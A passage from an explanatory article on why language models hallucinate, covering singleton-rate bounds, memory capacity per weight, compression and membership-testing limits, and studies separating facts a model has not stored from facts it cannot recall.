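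Measurements of real models support this indirectly. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested free-form answers. Like Wei and colleagues before them, they measured a model's confidence by how often it gave its most frequent answer, regardless of wording. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, this confidence reliably matched accuracy when pretrained models answered in a word or a sentence. It did not reliably match accuracy after post-training, or when the model wrote out its reasoning first. These tests measure calibration over ranges of confidence on particular sets of questions, which is related to *δ* but different from it.

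### Spelling, counting and capitals

Theorem 1 turns the question of which errors to expect into one about classification, which statisticians have studied for decades. Valid spelling follows patterns, so a good model can separate "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells words.

Counting letters also follows a rule, but some models represent the problem badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D. Letter-counting errors therefore need a different remedy from errors about a stranger's birthday, which better reasoning would not fix.

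A model can't reliably infer a country's capital from its name, so capitals are arbitrary in the same way as birthdays. But models rarely get capitals wrong, because the training text mentions every one many times. For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much of the subject the training text leaves out.

### Facts that appear exactly once

We can't directly count the facts missing from a body of text, but a method that Alan Turing developed and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because any of the 1,000 could equally well have been caught last, and only those 50 would then have belonged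 to a species the biologist had not already caught.

The missing mass is the probability that the next example will be new. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with a million independent examples, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability.

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in 2023. They considered a model that generates text without a prompt, and proved that its hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus its miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. The *Nature* paper derives a similar bound from the classification argument and adds prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the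 training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*, the total number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2 / |*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose the training data mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of those mentions are the only one for that person, giving a singleton rate of 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess these dates, so it should get about 20% of all birthdays in the further mentions wrong. The exact lower bound on the error rate of a perfectly calibrated model is about 19%. With only a million mentions and the same singleton rate, the allowance for chance is much larger and the bound falls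 to about 8%, although 20% is still the natural estimate.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not people. If 80 mentions concern ten celebrities and 20 concern 20 private individuals, the rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. The bound does not imply that a model will forget facts it saw once. The supplement describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data and guesses only when it has seen none. Its error rate is still about equal to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be made much stronger. Real models also forget or confuse facts they have seen, because their memory is finite.

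Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the errors. Writers admit ignorance based on what they themselves know, regardless of what the model has learned, and a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as its training text does. If the text answers a certain kind of question 90% of the time, the model will also answer about 90% of the time, including when it has to guess.

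Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why many facts could appear only once in training text, even if it is drawn from the whole web. Developers remove duplicate pages, and in many natural collections a steady fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings contain many such facts. Authors and publishers list books and articles in many places, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references, an error for which they have become notorious. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

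### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that choose each word or name based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the error rate stayed well below the share of records that appeared only once.

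They then trained four small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated more when a larger share of the biographies appeared only once in training. The formula also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated, so they repeated some training examples to cause miscalibration. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for particular facts did not fall, but it stopped improving, whereas it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

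The remedy worked less well on two versions of GPT-2. Late repetition made them hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Their experiments support the general relationship between rare facts and errors, but its exact size varied with the model and the data.

### What the theorems leave open

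The theorems in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* apply to models that match the distribution of their training text, as pretrained models roughly do. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answers "I don't know". Post-training can move a chatbot in that direction but makes it less calibrated. It has not gone further partly because of how developers score answers, as discussed later. Because post-training changes the model, the theorems can't be used to calculate a finished product's error rate, and the 12% of AA-Omniscience questions that Claude Fable 5.2 got wrong neither confirm nor refute them.

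Abandoning calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 paper, Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, also hallucinate. Adding training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

The theorem depends on the assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Many facts fall between these cases, such as birthplaces. A person's name and nationality make some birthplaces much more likely than others, so a model can guess better than the theorem allows.

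The *Nature* paper also assumes that the training data consists of the kinds of questions users ask, paired with answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher as a result, but they do not prove this. Their 20% figure is an illustrative example and was not measured on a real training set.

### False and outdated training text

Real training text also contains falsehoods, and a good predictor reproduces them. If one page in ten gives the wrong year for a battle, a calibrated model will give that year about one time in ten. Always choosing the most probable answer would remove this error. But if most pages repeat a misconception, a model that always chose the most probable answer would repeat it every time. The user could not detect that error by asking again, whereas the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave showed that it was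 guessing.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a single mistake can survive in training text. No such technique exists. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, the phrase may have originated when software read straight across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. It has since appeared in scientific papers and chatbot answers. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that Claude 3.5 also produced it, possibly because AI companies train on the same freely available data. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

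Popular misconceptions are more common than scanning errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that they learn by imitating what people write. The large models of the time were much less truthful than humans on the test, and the paper argued that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem. Post-training has since made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues.

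Pretraining may filter out some falsehoods on its own. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones his software could have generated. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution half of the combined probability.

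| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct solution (largest of the four main models, 86 million weights) |
|---|---|
| Random, different from problem to problem | 59.0% |
| Produced by one consistent false rule | 48.8% |

The three smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent rule, models of every size favored the correct solution about half the time, and the small shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. A popular misconception resembles the consistent rule more than it resembles random errors, so these results suggest that pretraining alone will not remove it. The evidence is limited, however, because models in another experiment favored the correct solution over a different false rule 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov could not establish why models filter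 out some errors and not others.

Longer pretraining does not reliably help either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that first shows a model examples of claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model must then judge claims that sound misleadingly true or false, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following the truth and following what sounded true.

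Other statements were true when written but have since become false. If a minister resigns after a model's training text ends, the model may still name her as the current minister, and checking the old text for errors would not have prevented this. Even a model trained on later text may get the answer wrong if pages from her years in office far outnumber those that report her resignation.

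## How does storing facts in limited memory make them unreliable?

A language model can also misstate a fact that its training text stated correctly, because its weights have to store what it learned from a much larger body of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 for every weight. The model can't keep all of that text, and it may misstate some of the facts it does keep.

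*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares language models to lossy compression, which saves space by discarding part of the original and later rebuilding an approximation. In 2013, a German construction company used a photocopier with this kind of compression to copy a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13, because the machine had stored a single image for patches that looked alike and printed it for each of them. A heavily compressed photo looks blurred, so the viewer can tell that something is missing, but the copied numbers were sharp and readable. Chiang argues that hallucinations are like those numbers, because only a comparison with the original exposes them.

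The comparison explains why the errors look plausible, but it doesn't predict how many facts a model of a given size can hold or how often the model will get facts wrong once they no longer all fit.

### How much a weight can store

Information theory measures storage in bits. Storing one of *K* equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 3.32 bits for a digit from 0 to 9, and about 8.5 bits for a birthday.

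In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how much factual knowledge a model can hold by inventing up to 10 million people and giving them random details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate that each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. They trained small models on every fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. They then calculated how many bits each model's weights must hold, at least, from the probabilities the model gave to the correct details. Across models with 1 million to 500 million weights, the maximum was slightly over 2 bits per weight and never exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights can store the details of about 4 million people.

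Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if its weights store something about that sequence. If a compression program using the model's probabilities could encode a sequence in 200 bits, the model must have stored the other 504. As the training set grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

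Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per weight probably comes from what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them, while Morris and colleagues counted everything in a sequence. The length of training also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li's models met each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, their capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test and got 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, with the same model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for models that memorised random labels. Bits per weight therefore depends on the task and training as well as the model, and values between 2 and 4 come from nearly ideal conditions.

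Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, so even these models use only a fraction of the available space. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not measurably reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight. People often round weights this way to run a model on a small computer.

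At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes a far less optimistic estimate from a 2024 study, that memorising Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion weights. The models in that study were trained on each fact 50 to 200 times, and their recall was still improving with more repetition.

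Ordinary training text is also much less concentrated than a set of biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with useless text so that only one token in eight came from a biography. Capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts repeated 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts repeated 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A model may therefore fail to store an obscure fact properly even when it has room for it.

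The link between size and knowledge also appears in models that people use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 freely downloadable models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Newer models did not answer significantly more of these questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used per token. These results are consistent with a limit on storage, but they do not confirm any particular number of bits per weight, because a wrong answer can have other causes.

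### When the facts no longer fit

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculated how many errors a shortage of memory must cause. They consider *N* possible questions, each with *K* possible answers, one of which is correct at random. A learner sees the correct answers to *M* of the questions and compresses them into *B* bits. It must then answer a question drawn at random from all *N*, without looking anything up. Its error rate *E* satisfies

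*E* ≥ (*M*/*N*) × *δ*\*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*).

*M*/*N* is the chance that the learner has seen the answer to the question. If it hasn't, it can only guess and is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*K*. *B*/*M* is the memory available for each fact it has seen, and *δ*\*(*B*/*M*) is the smallest share of those facts that any method could get wrong with that much memory.

The function *δ*\* comes from rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to describe the best possible lossy compression. A memory that reproduces *K*-way answers with a share *D* of them wrong needs at least

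*R*(*D*) = log<sub>2</sub> *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1)

bits per fact, where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log<sub>2</sub> *D* − (1 − *D*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *D*). Perfect storage costs log<sub>2</sub> *K*. Recording which answers are wrong would take *h*(*D*) bits per fact, and recording the right answers in those places would take *D* log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1). A memory that tolerates the errors saves both amounts. To find *δ*\* for a given amount of memory per fact, one looks for the *D* at which *R*(*D*) equals that amount.

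The proof uses the fact that a memory of *B* bits has at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different states. It can therefore hold at most *B* bits of information about the answers, and nothing the learner does afterwards can add more.

With 10 possible answers, each fact takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts perfectly. If the learner sees 100 facts, it has 1.6 bits for each, and *R*(*D*) equals 1.6 when *D* is about 27.5%. At least that share of the facts it has seen will come out wrong. If there are 200 possible questions, half of them unseen, the total error rate is at least

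0.5 × 27.5% + 0.5 × 90% = 58.75%,

or about 59%. Unlimited memory would lower it to 45%.

The most efficient method uses an enormous numbered collection of answer sheets, each with 100 random digits. The learner finds the sheet that matches the true answers in the most places and stores only its number. With 160 bits it can number 2<sup>160</sup> sheets, and the best of them will usually be right in just over 70 places, compared with about 53 if the learner stored 48 facts perfectly and guessed the rest. The sheet's other digits are wrong, but nothing marks them as wrong.

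The next table gives the minimum error rates that Wang and colleagues calculated for the same 160 bits and 5,000 possible questions.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Seen facts recalled wrongly | Wrong answers over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the learner sees more facts, it recalls each one less reliably, but its total error rate falls because it can do slightly better than guessing on more questions. More training data can therefore make a model worse at particular facts without making it worse overall. A learner could also ignore the extra facts to preserve its memory of the ones it already had.

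### Adding facts to a real model

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model with about 8 billion weights. They invented names, assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9 and trained the model to recall the digits. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The table shows the share of facts that the model recalled wrongly after training. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

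| Facts added | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, though with larger adapters the rise began at a higher number. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights as the smaller model, did only slightly better with an adapter of rank 16, getting 29.1% of 8,192 facts wrong. A version of Qwen trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 also made more errors when the researchers paraphrased the question, getting 19.6% of 2,048 facts wrong, compared with 5.2% when the question matched the training sentences.

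These results are in the predicted direction, but a full memory probably does not explain them. After a correction for lucky guesses, the rank-16 adapter recalled about 4,700 facts when trained on 8,192, but only about 1,200 when trained on 28,672. An ideal memory of the same size could still have held 4,700 of the larger set. All 28,672 facts should also have fitted easily, since that many random digits contain about 95,000 bits. Tan and colleagues stored more than twice that in an adapter with 406,000 weights, attached to a model about one-sixteenth the size of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues showed the model each fact only 20 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 repetitions to reach 2 bits per weight. Short training and interference between facts may therefore have caused many of the errors.

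Adapter size is only a rough measure of memory, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Tan and colleagues compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapter on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27 bits per weight, while the one on its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 0.53. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, the attention adapter stored nothing measurable. Wang and colleagues attached all their adapters to attention layers.

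### Why the errors are not blanks

The learner in the 160-bit example could have stored 48 facts perfectly and left the other 52 blank. It would then make no errors on the facts it had seen, but it would give 48 correct answers instead of just over 70, so the lossy memory scores higher if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the memory with blanks scores 48 and the lossy memory scores at most 45.

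Even this comparison makes leaving blanks look better than it is, because the bound assumes that the learner can tell which questions it has seen without using any memory. Recording which 100 of 200 questions those were would take about 196 bits, more than the whole memory for answers. A language model answering without documents has no index outside its weights, so it needs memory there to recognise when it does not hold a fact and should leave a blank.

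Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this problem as membership testing, in which the model must decide whether a plausible statement belongs to the set of known facts. Computer programs often do this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that Burton Bloom described in 1970. The filter is a row of bits, all 0 at first. To add an item, the program applies several hash functions, which turn the item into seemingly random positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, the program reads the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item is certainly not in the set. If all are 1, the program answers yes, although other items may have set those bits. The filter therefore never rejects a member, but it accepts some non-members, and nothing in its answer distinguishes them from members.

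If facts are very rare among plausible statements, any filter that accepts every known fact and at most a share *ε* of the false statements needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) bits per fact.

| False statements accepted | Minimum memory per fact |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| 0.01% | 13.3 bits |

Each halving of the false-acceptance rate takes one more bit per fact, and even a low rate can let through many falsehoods. If a filter holds 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers and accepts 1% of the others, it wrongly accepts about 100 billion numbers. Recognizing a fact can also take more memory than storing its answer. A memory that stored a digit for each fact and a separate check with a 1% false-acceptance rate would need about 10 bits per fact, so 160 bits would hold 16 facts instead of the 48 that would fit without the check.

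Guo and Li's theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. A model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the distribution of these scores for facts and *Q* their distribution for false statements. When facts are sparse, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

summed over the possible scores *x*. It measures how unlikely it is that the facts would have received their scores if they had been false statements. For a filter that always accepts facts, *P*("yes") is 1 and *Q*("yes") is *ε*, so the formula gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*).

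One might expect a model short of memory to be unsure about everything. Guo and Li show that this is not the best strategy under logarithmic loss, a standard training penalty that grows steeply when a model is confidently wrong. The best strategy gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of 0, but it gives a share *q* of them exactly the same high score as the facts. That share depends only on the memory:

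*q* = 2<sup>−(bits per fact)</sup>.

If a model has 3 bits of memory per fact, one in eight false statements looks as certain to it as a true one. Raising the confidence required for an answer does not help, because any cutoff that accepts the facts also accepts these falsehoods.

A model can reduce false acceptances by rejecting some facts it knows, but only within limits. With 6.6 bits per fact, wrongly rejecting 10% of the facts lowers the false-acceptance rate from 1% to about 0.4%. Unless the model rejects everything, lowering the rate to zero would take unlimited memory as the number of plausible falsehoods grows. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) extends the result and concludes that, with any limited number of bits per fact, the false-acceptance rate cannot approach zero if the model continues to recall a fixed share of the facts.

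Limited memory causes errors separately from the cause that Kalai and colleagues analysed, which was facts missing from the training text. Guo and Li assume that the training data contains no errors and count every statement outside it as false. A model with enough memory could then answer perfectly, so any errors come from the shortage of memory.

### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training very small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 weights, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings as true. Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the true ones. When they penalised missed true strings more heavily, the models accepted more of them but also many more false ones. Given the errors the models made, the gap between the two sets of scores was about 12% larger than the theoretical minimum, so the scores were close to the predicted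 pattern.

They then trained adapters on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real International Standard Book Numbers (ISBNs) from the Open Library catalogue. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so the model could not reject them by their form. Again, some false numbers received the same high scores as true ones. The results for all 12 runs were within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum. Earlier training on ordinary text helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs.

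In one ISBN run, the scores corresponded to 3.44 bits of memory per fact. Even an ideal memory of that size would give about 9% of false ISBNs the same confidence as real ones. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per weight, about a tenth of what the small transformers stored. This is another reason not to estimate memory from the number of weights.

The experiments support the theory for models that judge whether a given string is true. They don't directly test a chatbot that composes an answer, because the models never had to produce a string. The findings apply most closely to a chatbot that drafts an answer and then uses a confidence score to decide whether to give it. For facts without a pattern, that decision is subject to the same limit as a filter.

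### Facts that follow from other facts

Both theories assume that facts are random, which is when memory matters most, but real knowledge contains patterns. Chiang gives the example of a file with a million arithmetic problems and their answers. The best way to compress it is to store the rules of arithmetic, from which a program could reconstruct every answer. The bounds are therefore a guide to errors on arbitrary details, such as book numbers and strangers' birthdays, but may greatly overstate errors on facts that a model can work out.

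Wang and colleagues also derived a bound for structured facts. If each stored fact answers *c* questions, *M* facts cover *cM* questions, so *cM*/*N* replaces *M*/*N* in the formula. With 160 bits, 5,000 questions and 250 stored facts, the minimum total error is 88.2% if each fact answers one question and 71.6% if each answers ten. In both cases, the learner gets at least 53% of the stored facts wrong, and each wrong fact makes every answer that depends on it wrong.

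In tests on language models, 8,192 questions with unrelated answers produced 44.7% errors. When the answers to the same number of questions followed from only 820 underlying facts, errors fell to 9.1%. The improvement was smaller with more questions. With 28,672 questions and 2,868 underlying facts, the model got 56.3% wrong, a higher rate than for 8,192 unrelated facts. If only the number of independent facts mattered, the model should have done better, so deriving the answers probably introduced additional errors.

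Training also favours grammar over rare facts, and Guo and Li argue that this leaves much less memory for arbitrary facts than the number of weights suggests. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times, the largest model, with about 253 million weights, gave correct details about 40% of the time, while a model with 7.2 million weights got almost all the details wrong. For people who appeared less often, the models wrote fluent but false profiles instead of leaving the details out.

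## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model with limited memory may never have stored a fact, or may have lost it. It may also hold the fact in its weights but fail to produce it when a user asks. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call the first failure an empty shelf and the second a lost key. The strongest models they tested had stored nearly all of the facts in a sample from Wikipedia, but the models could not recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning (writing out intermediate text before the answer).

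The remedy depends on whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it. A larger model or more training data may supply missing facts, while better post-training or reasoning may help a model recall facts it already stores.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Researchers at Google Research and the Technion in Israel built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their models' training text. Software based on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact and used Google Search to discard questions with more than one right answer.

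One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, the passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. The model then gets four questions without the passage. Two ask, in different wording, who the bassist was, and the other two ask which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again.

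Each model answers every question eight times. If *c* of the answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the grade for the question is

*g* = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

A model has encoded a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the passage. It knows the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. The researchers asked the ordinary questions both with and without reasoning, but always tested encoding without it, so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts. They tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million responses.

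| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recalled 64%. All the models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of such facts by reasoning, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

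The two definitions exaggerate the gap, because encoding requires success on one task out of two and knowledge requires success on four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would count as having encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but as knowing only 66% of them (0.9⁴). This example overstates the effect, because a model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer the other. Some of the gap is real even without counting the reversed questions, since GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions, such as who the bassist was, for 17% of the facts it had encoded.

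### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of question wording in 104 comparisons between phrasing close to Wikipedia's and more natural phrasing. Recall depended much more on the subject's popularity and the direction of the question.

The researchers compared popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it, raising recall by 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones.

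Models are also subject to the "reversal curse": after training on "A is B", a model often cannot name A when asked about B. For example, the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "the Boardwalk" after the band's name, but not to predict "Oasis" after the club's name. The model may therefore answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" correctly but fail on "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

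Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and reversed questions about 74%. Reasoning cut this gap from nine points to two. The gap disappeared when the model could choose from four answers. On these multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models did better when the question was reversed, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

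The multiple-choice results do not establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models store the association in both directions but cannot always recall it in reverse. When "Oasis" is one of the options, the band's name is in the input, so a model that had stored only the original direction, from the band to the club, could still answer correctly. The results do show that the fact is not missing altogether, and that a user who already has a few candidates may do better by listing them.

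### Does memory still matter?

The memory limits in the previous section still matter even if the strongest models have encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, because those facts are relatively easy to store. They come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers describe them as relatively prominent. Even the rare ones are better documented than a stranger's birthday or the number of an obscure book. On Li's questions of increasing obscurity, accuracy kept rising with model size.

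Size also matters within WikiProfile, where the share of facts that Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 86% with 1 billion weights to 24% with 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues argue that greater size does not necessarily improve recall, because facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32% of the total. But that share rose partly because the larger model had encoded many more facts. The share of encoded facts that Gemma could recall, with or without reasoning, rose from about 10% to 59%.

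By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, the largest Gemma model had more than enough capacity to store all of these facts. It may have missed almost a quarter of them because they appeared too rarely in its training data.

The encoding test also gives the model strong cues, because the median passage is 100 words long and may narrow the possible answers considerably. Suppose there are 1,024 plausible bassists, so that identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. If the band's city, period and other members reduce the list to eight, the model needs only 3 more bits. A model that had stored only those 3 bits would pass the encoding test but fail a question that gave fewer clues. The test would then classify the fact as encoded but out of reach, even though part of it is missing.

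The smallest Gemma model passed for only 14% of the facts with the same passages, so cues alone don't reveal most of the answers. But a stronger model can infer more from the same passage. Testing a strong model on facts that became public only after its training would show how many answers it can guess this way.

### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning helps with questions that take several steps, but it also helps with single-step questions, which make up most of WikiProfile. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why it helps with single-step questions. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, an older set built from simple templates.

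The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones, but there were too few of them to compare precisely.

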